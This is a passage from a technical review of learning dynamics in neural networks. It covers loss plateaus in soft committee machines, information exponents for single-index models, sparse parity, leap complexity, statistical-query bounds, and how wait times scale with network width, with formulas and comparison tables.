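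Yoshida and Okada solved these equations for two erf units in each network. They counted the network as on a plateau whenever the logarithm of the loss fell at less than half its final speed, and took the median loss during that time as the plateau's height. When all eigenvalues equaled μ, a smaller μ made the plateau longer and lower. Its length grew faster than 1/μ, the factor by which a linear network slows down.

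The theory of the soft committee machine accounts for both effects. Inputs with variance μ act like inputs with variance 1 combined with a teacher of squared length μ and a learning rate multiplied by μ. West and Saad's 1/T² law then implies that, for small μ, the plateau lengthens as 1/μ³. At the symmetric fixed point, the loss is

(K/π)·[arcsin r − K·arcsin(r/K)], where r = μ/(1 + μ),

and this shrinks as μ³. A student that always outputs zero has a loss of (K/π)·arcsin r, which shrinks only in proportion to μ. The plateau therefore takes up an ever smaller share of the loss curve.

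The table below applies this to K = 2 and the mean eigenvalues that Yoshida and Okada report for the two datasets. The escape times come from a formula that Worschech and Rosenow derived for small learning rates in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2025).

| Mean eigenvalue μ | Share of the zero-output loss left on the plateau | Escape time relative to μ = 1 |
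|---|---|---|
| 15.9 (IRIS) | 20% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 1 |
| 0.112 (MNIST) | 0.13% | 190 |

At the same small learning rate, MNIST-scale inputs would give a plateau about 10,000 times as long as the one from IRIS-scale inputs. But that plateau would begin only after the loss had fallen by 99.87%, so on an ordinary plot it would look like the end of training. Yoshida and Okada also raise the possibility that the MNIST runs were on a very long, very low plateau that went unnoticed.

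The two mean eigenvalues probably exaggerate the contrast. They match the average squared input in each dataset, which includes the mean as well as the variance, but the theory assumes zero-mean inputs. In IRIS, sepals average 5.8 cm in length, but the average variance of the four measurements is only about 1.1. The corresponding variance in MNIST is about 0.07, so the IRIS variance is still larger, but by a factor of about 17 instead of 142.

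The spread of the eigenvalues separately affects the length of the plateau. Yoshida and Okada kept the mean eigenvalue at 1 and gave half of the directions a variance above 1 and the other half a variance equally far below it. The plateau got shorter as the gap between the two variances grew.

### Inputs with a power-law spectrum

In many real datasets, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix fall off roughly as a power law. Worschech and Rosenow modelled this with L distinct eigenvalues, each shared by d/L directions. The l-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/l^(1+β), and the eigenvalues average 1 over all d directions. The student and teacher each have M hidden units, and their outputs include a factor of 1/√M.

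The height of the plateau depends on two properties of the teacher. T₁ is the squared length of its weight vectors, measured with Σ, and D₁ is the sum of one vector's overlaps with all the others. On the plateau, the overlap between student units is

Q* = 1/[M(1 + T₁)/(T₁ + D₁) − 1].

With T₁ = 1 and D₁ = 0, this gives 1/(2M − 1), the same as for uncorrelated inputs. But a random teacher deviates from these values because a few directions with large variance dominate the overlaps. If L grows in proportion to d, the deviations persist even for infinitely many inputs, so the height and length of the plateau can differ between runs.

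For T₁ = 1 and a teacher with perpendicular vectors, the escape time, over which the signal grows by a factor of e, is

τ_esc = (π/2η)·(2M − 1)^(1/2)·(2M + 1)^(3/2)/T₂,

where T₂ is the mean squared eigenvalue. The plateau lasts for τ_esc multiplied by ½·ln d plus a constant that depends on the initial weights. With a single eigenvalue, T₂ = 1 and the formula reduces to Saad and Solla's result, apart from a factor of M due to the scaling of the output. Spreading the eigenvalues raises T₂ and shortens the wait. In Yoshida and Okada's test with two eigenvalues, T₂ cannot exceed 2, so the formula allows the escape time to fall by half at most.

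A power law can have a much larger effect. For large L, T₂ grows in proportion to L, and the escape time scales as

τ_esc ∝ M²/(ηL).

With β = 1, for example, T₂ is about 2.1 for L = 4, 6.9 for L = 16 and 26 for L = 64. Worschech and Rosenow simulated these cases with two hidden units and 1,024 inputs. As L increased, the plateau shortened and eventually disappeared. The final descent also became slower, and its early part changed from an exponential to a power law.

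They also varied M from 2 to 7 with L = 4, and L from 25 to 500 with M = 6. The measured plateau lengths illustrate the predicted growth with M² and 1/L, although the range of M is narrow.

The number of distinct eigenvalues, L, can also change how the plateau grows with input dimension. The formula gives the plateau length in samples divided by d, so with equal eigenvalues the number of samples grows as d·ln d. If L rises in proportion to d, it cancels the factor of d, and at fixed η and M the predicted number of samples grows only as ln d. A size sweep on uncorrelated inputs may therefore badly overestimate the growth on real data, although this prediction extrapolates into the regime where runs differ most from each other.

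### Whether idealised data create the plateau

Independent inputs of equal variance clearly lengthen these plateaus. But the plateaus are unlikely to be only an artefact of such data, because they also appeared in the IRIS runs, which used real measurements and labels.

A model with more realistic inputs also counts against it. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) generated inputs that lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, as images do. By the estimates they cite, MNIST images vary in only about 14 dimensions, although each has 784 pixels. The generated inputs are correlated and not normally distributed, and the label depends only on the position on the surface. Hidden units still specialised during training, as in the classical model. Networks also learned functions of increasing complexity,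 both on this model and on real image datasets. That similarity makes the model more credible, but it concerns the order of learning and does not measure any plateau.

The quantitative predictions have had less testing. Goldt and colleagues point out that Yoshida and Okada's equations implicitly assume normally distributed inputs. The equations also assume a very large input dimension, but IRIS has only four inputs. Worschech and Rosenow compared their theory with image data only for linear networks, whose hidden units do not need to specialise. Those images came from the CIFAR-5m dataset and were synthetic. For MNIST, the most direct test would be to continue training long after the loss seems to have settled and plot the loss on a logarithmic scale. If the loss dropped late and the hidden units' weight vectors separated, that would reveal a plateau that had been too low to see.

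## Finding a hidden direction or a parity in many input dimensions

A network with a single hidden unit can also get stuck on a plateau, even though it has no interchangeable units to separate. Its weight vector has to turn towards one particular direction in d dimensions, and a random starting vector is almost perpendicular to that direction. The plateau's length depends strongly on the target function. With one-pass SGD, learning the target z³ takes a number of samples proportional to d, whereas learning z³ − 3z takes about d².

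### The information exponent

Theorists study this problem with the single-index model. Each input x has d independent standard normal components. The teacher labels it with f(w*·x), where w* is a fixed vector of length 1. The student computes f(w·x) with the same f, and training rescales w to length 1 after every step. The overlap m = w·w* measures progress. Its size is about 1/√d at a random start and 1 when the student has found the direction.

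Hermite polynomials show how the loss depends on m. After the constant, the first three are

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

If two vectors of length 1 have overlap m, the average of He_j(w·x)·He_k(w*·x) is k!·m^k when j = k and zero otherwise. The function f is a sum of terms (c_k/k!)·He_k(z), where c_k is the average of f(z)·He_k(z) over a standard normal z. With half the squared error as the loss, the average loss is therefore

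L(m) = Σ (c_k²/k!)·(1 − m^k).

When m is small, the lowest power dominates. The information exponent p is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which c_k is not zero. Near m = 0 the loss falls as m^p, which gives the escape equation with q = p − 1:

- p = 1 for z, z³, ReLU and the sigmoid. The loss already slopes downward at m = 0, so there is no saddle.
- p = 2 for z² and |z|. This gives q = 1, as at a strict saddle.
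- p = 3 for z³ − 3z. This gives q = 2, as at a saddle that is not strict.

Since z³ = He₃(z) + 3·He₁(z), subtracting 3z removes the only low-degree signal. High exponents also occur outside polynomials: z²·exp(−z²) has p = 4.

If p is odd and at least 3, the sign of the starting overlap matters too. If m starts negative, training raises it towards zero and then stalls. The sample counts below apply to a positive start, which a single random unit has half the time.

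### From flow time to samples

Under gradient flow, the escape equation gives a wait of about ln d for p = 2 and d^((p−2)/2) for p ≥ 3. The number of samples also depends on how small the learning rate has to be, which Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) explain with a short calculation in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*.

The gradient from one example has d components of order 1, so its squared length is about d. Its average component towards w* is only about m^(p−1). Leaving out constants in the first term, one step with learning rate η changes the overlap on average by

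η·m^(p−1) − ½·η²·d·m.

The negative term comes from the rescaling. Each step adds a nearly random vector of squared length η²d to w, and shrinking the result back to length 1 shrinks the overlap with it. The overlap grows on average only if η is below about 2m^(p−2)/d. At the starting overlap of 1/√d, this limit is of order d^(−p/2) for p ≥ 2. Dividing the flow time by the learning rate gives

d^((p−2)/2) / d^(−p/2) = d^(p−1) samples for p ≥ 3.

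For p = 2, the same division gives d·ln d. For p = 1, a learning rate of order 1/d gives a count proportional to d. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* proves that these counts suffice up to logarithmic factors, and that one-pass SGD with suitably small learning rates cannot succeed with fewer.

The table shows what happens when d doubles, leaving out constants and further logarithms.

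| p | Flow time | Samples, d = 1,000 | Samples, d = 2,000 | Growth in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 times |
| 2 | ln d | 6,900 | 15,200 | 2.2 times |
| 3 | √d | 1 million | 4 million | 4 times |
| 4 | d | 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 times |

For p = 3, the same plateau lengthens by a factor of 1.4 when measured in flow time, 2 in samples divided by d, and 4 in samples.

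### A search dominated by noise

With p = 3 and d = 1,000, gradient flow would need a time of about √d, or 32. Most of the million samples are needed to average out noise. Each example shifts the overlap by a random amount of order η, but the systematic shift is only η·m², or η/1,000 at the start. Over T examples, the random shifts add up to about η√T and the systematic ones to ηT/d, so the systematic part exceeds the noise only after about d² examples. The learning rate cancels out of this comparison, so tuning it does not help.

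For p ≥ 3, the overlap wanders for much of the plateau, so repeated runs can leave it at very different times. By contrast, when hidden units specialise in the soft committee machine, training escapes slowly along a clear downhill direction. There, as for p = 2, the systematic push overtakes the noise after about d examples, and the overlap then grows fairly predictably.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* shows in simulations with 3,000 inputs how much the starting point matters. From random starts on z³ − 3z, the runs used most of the 90 million samples searching for the hidden direction, and individual runs did not follow the average dynamics closely. From a starting overlap of 0.5, the runs stayed close to the average dynamics and converged within 1.5 million samples for both z² and z³ − 3z.

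The lower bound behind the d^(p−1) law originally depended on rescaling the weights and on a learning rate of about d^(−p/2). For p ≥ 3, the same proof gives only d^(p/2) if the learning rate may be as large as 1/d. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that under ordinary SGD, with one example per step and no rescaling, two-layer networks with common activation functions need about d^(p−1) samples to learn a bounded target with p ≥ 2. Their result allows learning rates up to about 1/√d, which is a thousand times d^(−p/2) when p = 3 and d = 1,000.

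Barzilai and Shamir's proof compares training to a random walk. Every update to a unit's weights is a multiple of the current input vector. If these multiples were constants, the weights would drift equally in all directions and their overlap with w* would stay near 1/√d. They showed that this is still roughly true of the real updates, provided that the average gradient is weak and that rare, very large gradients do not dominate. For deep networks, they had to assume that the relevant measure of gradient size does not grow with d, and that the first layer is much narrower than d.

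They also give an example in which p is misleading. The target sin(u·x), where u has length √d, has an information exponent of 1, but its first coefficient, c_1, is √d·exp(−d/2), or about 2×10⁻²¹ for d = 100. For large d, SGD makes practically no progress on it even after exp(d^(1/3)) steps. The d^(p−1) law doesn't apply here because it assumes the coefficient c_p stays the same size as d grows.

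### Lowering the exponent

Damian, Nichani and their co-authors reduced the count from d^(p−1) to about d^(p/2) by smoothing the loss. At each step, they replaced the loss at w with its average over points displaced from w by a distance λ in random perpendicular directions. Such a displacement adds a random amount ζ to the overlap, with mean zero and variance λ²/d. Before rescaling, a cubic term then becomes

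average of (m + ζ)³ = m³ + 3m·λ²/d,

which contains a linear term that was not there before. Averaging also dampens the gradient noise. The best distance is of order d^(1/4), far larger than the length of w itself. For p = 3 and d = 1,000, the count falls from a million to about 32,000, and doubling d multiplies it by 2.8 instead of 4.

Another approach is to transform the labels. For f(z) = z³ − 3z, the average of f(z)²·He₂(z) is 36, so squaring the labels produces a target with p = 2. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent p* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), p* is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. Polynomials with a high p are therefore hard for ordinary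 SGD but not for every efficient method.

For some targets, no relabelling lowers the exponent. One example is z²·exp(−z²), where each label below the maximum comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. The contributions of these two values to the degree-2 coefficient cancel exactly, whatever number replaces the label. Odd degrees vanish by symmetry, so p* is 4, the same as p. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that high label noise can make learning harder even when p* is favourable.

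SGD can implicitly transform labels if it uses an example twice. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) analyses two consecutive steps on the same example. The first step, with learning rate η, moves the weights along the input in proportion to the label y, which changes the unit's activation on that example by about η·d·y. The next gradient contains a further factor of y, which produces terms in y² and higher powers. Those terms matter only if η is large enough. With η of order 1/d, the number of samples needed for a polynomial target can fall to about d, but with η below about d^(−(p+1)/2) it stays at d^(p−1).

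They found a similar transition without a repeated step on the same weights. Their alternating method updates the output weight with learning rate η, then uses the same example to update the input weights. For z³ − 3z, the count stays at about d² until η reaches roughly 1/√d, and above that threshold it falls to about d/η². With d = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.03, and η = 0.1 would reduce the count from a million to about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A simulation with 50 inputs showed both regimes. The learning rate can change the measured exponent as well as the length of the plateau, so a size sweep has to specify how η changes with d.

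### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval means recovering a direction w* from the labels (w*·x)², which lack the sign of w*·x. It has p = 2, and no relabelling can lower this exponent because the function is even. The remaining question is whether training can avoid the factor of ln d.

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, studied gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step. Reusing the data was not enough by itself to find the hidden direction. With the correlation loss, which rewards agreement between the student's output and the label, gradient flow on a dataset much smaller than d·ln d ended with almost no overlap.

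A few extreme examples cause this. The flow converges to the leading eigenvector of a matrix that sums y·x·xᵀ over the dataset. With n examples, the hidden direction contributes an eigenvalue of order n. The largest label is of order ln n and its input has squared length d, so that single example contributes an eigenvalue of order d·ln n. The flow converges toward that example's input instead of the hidden direction unless n is large enough to make the hidden direction's eigenvalue the larger of the two.

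When Kovačević and colleagues truncated the square to bound the labels, a number of examples proportional to d was enough if the data were reused, while one-pass SGD still needed about d·ln d. They also proved that, with the squared loss and small starting weights, full-batch training recovers the direction exactly from order d examples in order ln d steps. Reusing the data therefore removes the logarithm from the number of examples, but the plateau, measured in training steps, can still lengthen as ln d.

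Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, analysed phase retrieval under gradient flow with uneven input variances, where the variance of the i-th input falls as i^(−a), with a > 1. A steeper spectrum made the overlap grow faster and sped up the escape, but the escape time remained of order ln d. Worschech and Rosenow's prediction for two-layer networks also contains a factor of ln d.

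Convergence after the escape is slower, however. Bringing the overlap and the student's weighted length within ε of their final values takes a time of up to about ε^(−2a/(a−1))·ln(1/ε). For a = 2, halving ε makes this bound at least 16 times as long. The average squared error of the weights hardly changes during this time, because most weights belong to inputs with very small variance. The loss depends little on those inputs, so it falls much earlier. A plot of the weight error would therefore still show a plateau long after the loss has fallen.

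### Sparse parity

Sparse parity is the counterpart of a hidden direction for binary inputs. The input is d random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, but the learner isn't told which k. A learner that has found only some of these bits can't predict the label better than chance, because even the product of all but one of them has zero correlation with the label.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) trained many kinds of network on this task with fresh examples at every step. The inputs had d = 10, 20 or 30 bits, and the parities used k = 2, 3 or 4 of them. The main set of 15 configurations included ordinary two-layer networks, single units with oscillating activation functions, and networks that multiply several weighted sums. Within 100,000 steps, every configuration reached 100% accuracy in at least 5 of 25 trials for at least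 one learning rate. The time to converge was at most c·d^(αk), with small constants c and α that depended on the architecture.

The exponent increased with the input dimension d, so a power law fitted to small values of d would underestimate the plateau's length at large d. In two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 polynomial units, the error fell steadily from the start, with no plateau.

For even k, the gradient of a single ReLU unit shows where the power of d comes from. Suppose all its weights start at 1. The average gradient for the weight on bit i then depends on how the label multiplied by bit i correlates with the input's majority, which is whether it contains more +1s than −1s. If bit i belongs to the parity, multiplying by it cancels it and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, which has a correlation of about d^(−(k−1)/2) with the majority. If not, the result is a product of k + 1 bits,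 and the correlation is about d^(−(k+1)/2).

For d = 100 and k = 4, this is roughly 0.001 for a relevant bit and 0.00001 for an irrelevant one. Detecting a signal of 0.001 takes about d^(k−1) examples, or a million. The exponent is the same as for a hidden direction with p = k, because in both cases the signal is the (k − 1)th power of a typical overlap of 1/√d.

Barak and colleagues also examined whether SGD was trying subsets at random. A random search would be most likely to succeed right at the start, but in a million runs, none finished much earlier than the median. When they repeated runs from the same initial weights with different batches, the loss curves were similar, so the wait depended mainly on the initialisation. Those runs used batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, which probably reduced the noise enough to keep training close to the average dynamics.

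They found progress in the weights while the loss was still flat. They measured the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which rose gradually during the plateau and behaved differently when they trained on random labels. The measure works because the accumulated change in the weights approximates the average initial gradient, in which the relevant bits stand out.

A long plateau provably occurs in a simplified network that divides the d input bits into k blocks, each containing one relevant bit, and multiplies together one weighted sum from each block. Under gradient flow from equal weights, the relevant weights all obey the escape equation with q = k − 1. For k ≥ 3, the error stays above 49% for all but a fraction of order (d/k)^(1−k/2) of the time to convergence. With four blocks of 100 bits each, that fraction is about 1%, up to a constant factor.

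### Staircases and leap complexity

Lower-order terms in the target can shorten the wait dramatically. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four hidden bits:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The product alone takes about d³ steps of one-pass SGD, because the network has to find all four bits at once. The sum takes about d steps. Its term z₁ reveals one bit directly. Once the network has found that bit, z₁z₂ provides a strong signal for the second, and each later term does the same for the next bit.

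The leap of a target describes the hardest stage of this process. It is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the terms introduce one, two and four new variables, so the leap is 4. With Gaussian inputs, each new variable counts as many times as the degree of its Hermite polynomial, so the leap of a target with one hidden direction and a single Hermite term is its information exponent.

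Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass SGD needs about d steps when the leap is 1 and about d^(leap−1) steps when it is 2 or more. The table gives these estimates for three functions of six hidden bits, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Steps | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| Full staircase from z₁ to z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | d | 100 |

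They proved a version of the conjecture for certain sums of Hermite products with Gaussian inputs. The proof covers a training procedure that trains the network's two layers separately and limits the size of the weights. For binary inputs, the conjecture excludes a few exceptional choices of coefficients. It also assumes that the number of hidden variables stays fixed as d grows.

A simulation with ordinary training of both layers produced the predicted sequence of plateaus. The input had 100 bits, and the target was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in that order, and the loss dropped after each plateau. The simulation used only one value of d, so it is stronger evidence for the sequence than for the exponents.

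The information exponent describes only the initial search, so a target with p = 1 can still have a long plateau later in training. The leap covers all of training, but it can still miss useful structure. For sums over many hidden directions, Ren and Lee (2025) found in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* that quadratic terms can first narrow the search to a small subspace, where finding the individual directions takes far fewer samples.

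### What statistical-query bounds imply

Many claims that such waits are unavoidable rest on the statistical-query model. A statistical-query algorithm specifies a function of the input and label and receives that function's average to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples. A correlational query is restricted to the average of the label multiplied by a function of the input. The average gradient of the squared loss consists of such correlations, plus terms that do not involve the label.

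For one hidden direction, the correlational bound corresponds to about d^(p/2) samples, assuming τ equals the usual sampling error, 1/√n for n examples. Ordinary SGD takes d^(p−1) samples, so the bound explains only part of its wait when p ≥ 3. Smoothing the loss removes the excess. If the algorithm can query any function of the label, the bound falls to d^(p*/2) for p* ≥ 2. A number of examples proportional to d is enough in principle to determine the direction, so none of these limits comes from a lack of information.

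The contrast is greater for parities. With d = 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible parities, and each example rules out about half of those that remain, so around 15 examples usually identify the right one. But a statistical-query algorithm with constant noise needs on the order of d^k queries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the parity may involve any subset of the bits, the algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. A query with tolerance τ can effectively test only about 1/τ² candidates out of 2^d.

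An algorithm with access to individual examples can avoid the problem. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time. Elimination fails when some labels are wrong. Researchers believe that any algorithm needs about d^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to learn sparse parities from noisy labels.

A bound on queries or samples also does not determine the number of training steps. Barak and colleagues showed that with a batch of about d^k examples, the relevant bits emerge in a single SGD step. A plot of loss against steps then shows no plateau, although training still has to process all those examples.

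The bounds also don't apply directly to SGD, whose noise comes from random examples. The statistical-query model lets an adversary choose the error, so its predictions can be too pessimistic. Barzilai and Shamir cite earlier work in which SGD learned parities efficiently by training a specially constructed network. However, that network is highly artificial, and experiments with standard networks still suggest that parities are hard to learn.

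The predictions can also be too optimistic. Learning the parity of all d bits requires no queries, because there is only one candidate. However, Abbe and colleagues note that a network can learn it efficiently from initial weights of +1 and −1, but not necessarily from Gaussian ones. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the same function in a tree-shaped tensor network, a model that combines the bits in pairs. It proves that this network has no poor local minima of minimum norm. Yet from a point where the network has "halfway" learned the parity, every descent path has order at least d/2. The loss falls along such a path, but so slowly at first that gradient descent could take extremely long to follow it.

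## How the wait changes when the network gets wider

Making a network wider can mean adding hidden units to the student while the task stays the same, adding them to the teacher so that the student has more to learn, or letting both networks grow in proportion to the input dimension. In the soft committee machine results, the student and teacher were widened together, so their effects can't be separated. With quadratic hidden units, the two widths can be varied separately, and nearly all of the extra wait comes from widening the teacher.

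### Extra student units and extra teacher units

Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, studied a student with K hidden units and a teacher with M. Each unit squares its weighted sum, and the network outputs the average:

student output = (1/K)·Σ (w_i·x/√d)².

The teacher has the same form, with M perpendicular weight vectors of squared length d. Inputs are Gaussian, the loss is the squared error, and training is one-pass SGD. When each network has one unit, the problem is phase retrieval.

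When d is large and K and M are fixed, the overlaps (inner products divided by d) follow differential equations, as in Saad and Solla's model. If the learning rate η is also small, the overlaps depend on η and the number of training examples only through t = η × examples/d. The student vectors start perpendicular to each other, with squared length d and random overlaps of about 1/√d with the teacher vectors.

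Their squared lengths first shrink to K/(K + 2) of the starting value, in a time that does not depend on d. For K = M = 3, this lowers the loss from 1.33 to 1.07, where it stays. Two things then happen on the plateau:

- the overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit grows at the rate 8/(KM);
- the overlap between two student units shrinks at the rate 16/(K(K + 2)).

(The paper's main text gives the second rate as a growth rate, but its appendix and Hessian both imply decay.) The growth follows the escape equation with q = 1 and c = 8/(KM). Each student unit aligns independently of the others, so adding units does not speed up its alignment.

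At a fixed learning rate, extra student units even slow the escape. The output is an average over K units, so each unit's updates shrink as 1/K. A higher learning rate can compensate. For M = 3, Bocchi and colleagues found numerically that the learning rate with the fastest escape rises in proportion to K. With this scaling, and with s = t/K as the new measure of time, K drops out of the growth rate. Averaged over random starts, the loss falls by the fraction

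(4/d)·(e^(16s/M) − 1) / (2/M + 2/(K + 2)).

The time constant is M/16, so it depends only on the teacher. The student's width appears only in the denominator, which is the loss on the plateau. Going from K = M to an infinitely wide student reduces this denominator by less than half, which saves at most ln 2, or about 0.7, time constants. For comparison, the formula gives a total wait of about seven time constants for K = M = 3 and d = 10,000, if we extrapolate it to the point where the loss has fallen by half. A wider student can also shorten the wait in individual runs because it has more random starting overlaps, and the unit that starts best aligned escapes first.

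The factor of M comes partly from how the teacher is defined. The label is an average over the teacher's units, so each unit contributes only 1/M of it. A different output scaling could change the power of M, just as it changed the power of K in the committee machine.

The Hessian is consistent with this. At the plateau's saddle point it has Kd eigenvalues, of which KM are negative, all equal to −8/(KM). Downhill directions therefore make up a fraction M/d of all directions, whatever the student's width K. With K = 6, M = 3 and d = 10,000, there are 18 downhill directions, 21 uphill ones and 59,961 flat ones. The ratio of downhill to flat directions is M/(d − M − K/2 − ½), so it depends only slightly on K.

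Bocchi and colleagues tested the equations in simulations with these values of K, M and d and a learning rate of 0.01. The average of ten runs closely followed the predicted overlaps, vector lengths and loss. The simulations are good evidence for the equations at one pair of widths, but the dependence on K and M comes from the theory.

The units of a quadratic network also never have to specialise, meaning that they don't have to match individual teacher units. Mixing them by a rotation leaves the output unchanged, so the zero-loss solutions form a continuous family, which has 12 dimensions for K = 6 and M = 3. Training ends at the solution in this family closest to the starting weights. With most other activation functions, the student has to specialise, which causes a second, much longer wait in wide networks.

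### Width that grows with the input dimension

Zhou and colleagues gave the student and the teacher the same width k and let k grow in proportion to d. The output is the sum of the hidden units divided by √k. The output weights are fixed, and the teacher's weights are random. Training is again one-pass SGD, with the student's weight matrix rescaled to the same total length after every step.

The student learns the linear part of the target after about d/η steps and the quadratic part after about d²/η. (Odd activation functions such as tanh and erf have no quadratic part, so they skip the second stage.) Once the student has learned both parts, its weight vectors have the same sum as the teacher's, and its weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW = W₀ᵀW₀, where W₀ is the teacher's matrix. These conditions determine W only up to a rotation that mixes the hidden units, as in a quadratic network. For ReLU,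 the plateau loss formula of Zhou and colleagues implies that the loss has by then fallen by about 97% from its initial value. Training can't remove the rest until the hidden units specialise.

On this plateau, each student unit has only small random overlaps, of order 1/√k, with the individual teacher units, and these overlaps grow very slowly at first. The student units do not become almost identical to one another, whereas those in a narrow committee machine do.

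How quickly the wait grows with network width depends on the specialisation exponent r, the lowest degree above 2 at which the activation function has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. This exponent is 3 for tanh, erf and ELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and 4 for ReLU. The information exponent would not predict this wait, because it also includes degrees 1 and 2 and is therefore 1 for all four functions.

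Let ω be the overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit, and let b² = c_r²/r!, where c_r is the Hermite coefficient of degree r. On the plateau, one training step changes ω on average by about

(2ηb²/(kd))·[r·ω^(r−1) − η·L·a·ω].

Here a is the average squared slope of the activation function, and L·b² is approximately the loss on the plateau. The first term in the square brackets is the useful signal, and the second is noise from rescaling the weights, as in the search for a single hidden direction.

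Without the noise term, this is the escape equation with q = r − 1 and c = 2rηb²/(kd). The starting signal is the largest of a student unit's k overlaps, because that is the one most likely to win. The largest of k random overlaps is of order √(log k/k); with k = 560, it is roughly three times a typical one. The wait is about ω₀^(−(r−2))/c, and since d is proportional to k, this gives

(k/log k)^((r−2)/2) · k²/(ηb²) = k^(1+r/2) / [ηb²·(log k)^((r−2)/2)] steps,

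up to a constant. Zhou and colleagues call this the gradient-flow time.

The noise term limits the learning rate. The overlap grows only if η is below r·ω^(r−2)/(L·a), and at the start of the plateau this limit is of order (log k/k)^((r−2)/2). Substituting it for η gives the noise-limited time:

k^r / (log k)^(r−2) steps.

The table shows how much longer the wait becomes when k and d both double, ignoring the logarithms.

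| Exponent r | Example | Fixed learning rate | Noise-limited learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | tanh, erf, ELU | 5.7 times | 8 times |
| 4 | ReLU | 8 times | 16 times |

For comparison, finding a single hidden direction with information exponent r takes about d^(r−1) samples. The wide network takes about k times as many because each student unit has to learn one of the k teacher units from their combined output, and contributes only a small part of its own network's output.

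Results for narrow networks do not carry over to wide ones. In a narrow committee machine with the output divided by √K and a fixed small learning rate, the wait is proportional to K²·d·ln d samples. Extending this result to K proportional to d would give K³·log K for erf units, but Zhou and colleagues' formula gives only K^2.5/√(log K).

The derivation by Zhou and colleagues has a gap. At the start, other overlaps contribute terms to the growth of ω that are as large as the signal. They assume that these terms do not cancel the growth on average, and they checked this numerically.

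They trained networks with k = d at a fixed learning rate of 0.1, using activation functions with r = 3, 4, 5 and 6. The largest networks had 560 hidden units and 560 inputs. They found the one-to-one pairing of student and teacher units with the strongest match, and counted specialisation as starting when this match rose 0.1 above its plateau value. For every r, the measured times followed the gradient-flow formula, even though the learning rate did not fall as the networks grew.

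### Quadratic shielding

Zhou and colleagues explain this agreement by quadratic shielding, in which the parts of the target that the student has already learned keep the noise from building up. Each new example disturbs the whole weight matrix, including its linear and quadratic parts. A disturbance that spoils either part raises the loss in a direction that training corrects quickly, so only noise that leaves both parts intact can accumulate. With k = d = 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, this correction takes about 25,000 steps, which is short compared with the plateau.

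The variance of the noise from a single step is proportional to b², while the variance that accumulates over long times is proportional to b⁴. The difference is large because b is small for common activation functions. The highest usable learning rate increases by a factor of a/b², which is about 75 for ReLU, and the noise-limited wait falls by the same factor. Shielding does not change the power of k, so doubling the size of a ReLU network still makes the noise-limited wait about 16 times as long.

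To test the mechanism directly, Zhou and colleagues made 16 copies of a student that had already reached the plateau, trained each on different examples, and measured how fast the copies' overlaps drifted apart. The drift was proportional to b² over short times and to b⁴ over times longer than the correction time, as predicted.

This is stronger evidence than the agreement at a fixed learning rate, because for r = 3 a learning rate of 0.1 was within the noise limit even without shielding. That limit works out at about 0.16 for the largest network and is higher for smaller ones. The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence, because the calculation assumes the weights always satisfy the two matching conditions exactly.

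### Training sets of fixed size

In one-pass SGD, a longer run also means more data. With a fixed training set, the loss may instead be flat because there are too few examples to favour specialised units at all. Equilibrium theory studies this case by finding which weights are typical after very long, noisy training. That depends on both error and entropy, which measures how many weight settings produce the same overlaps. Unspecialised settings have higher error but are far more numerous, so they dominate until there are enough examples for the difference in error to outweigh the difference in entropy.

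Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr worked this out in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998) for erf units with K = M, in the limit of very noisy training. The outcome depends on the load βP/(Kd), which is the number of examples P per student weight, multiplied by β. The temperature 1/β sets the noise level. The table gives the load at each transition.

| Hidden units | A specialised state appears | It becomes the favoured state | The unspecialised state stops being stable |
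|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| K = 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Large K | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |

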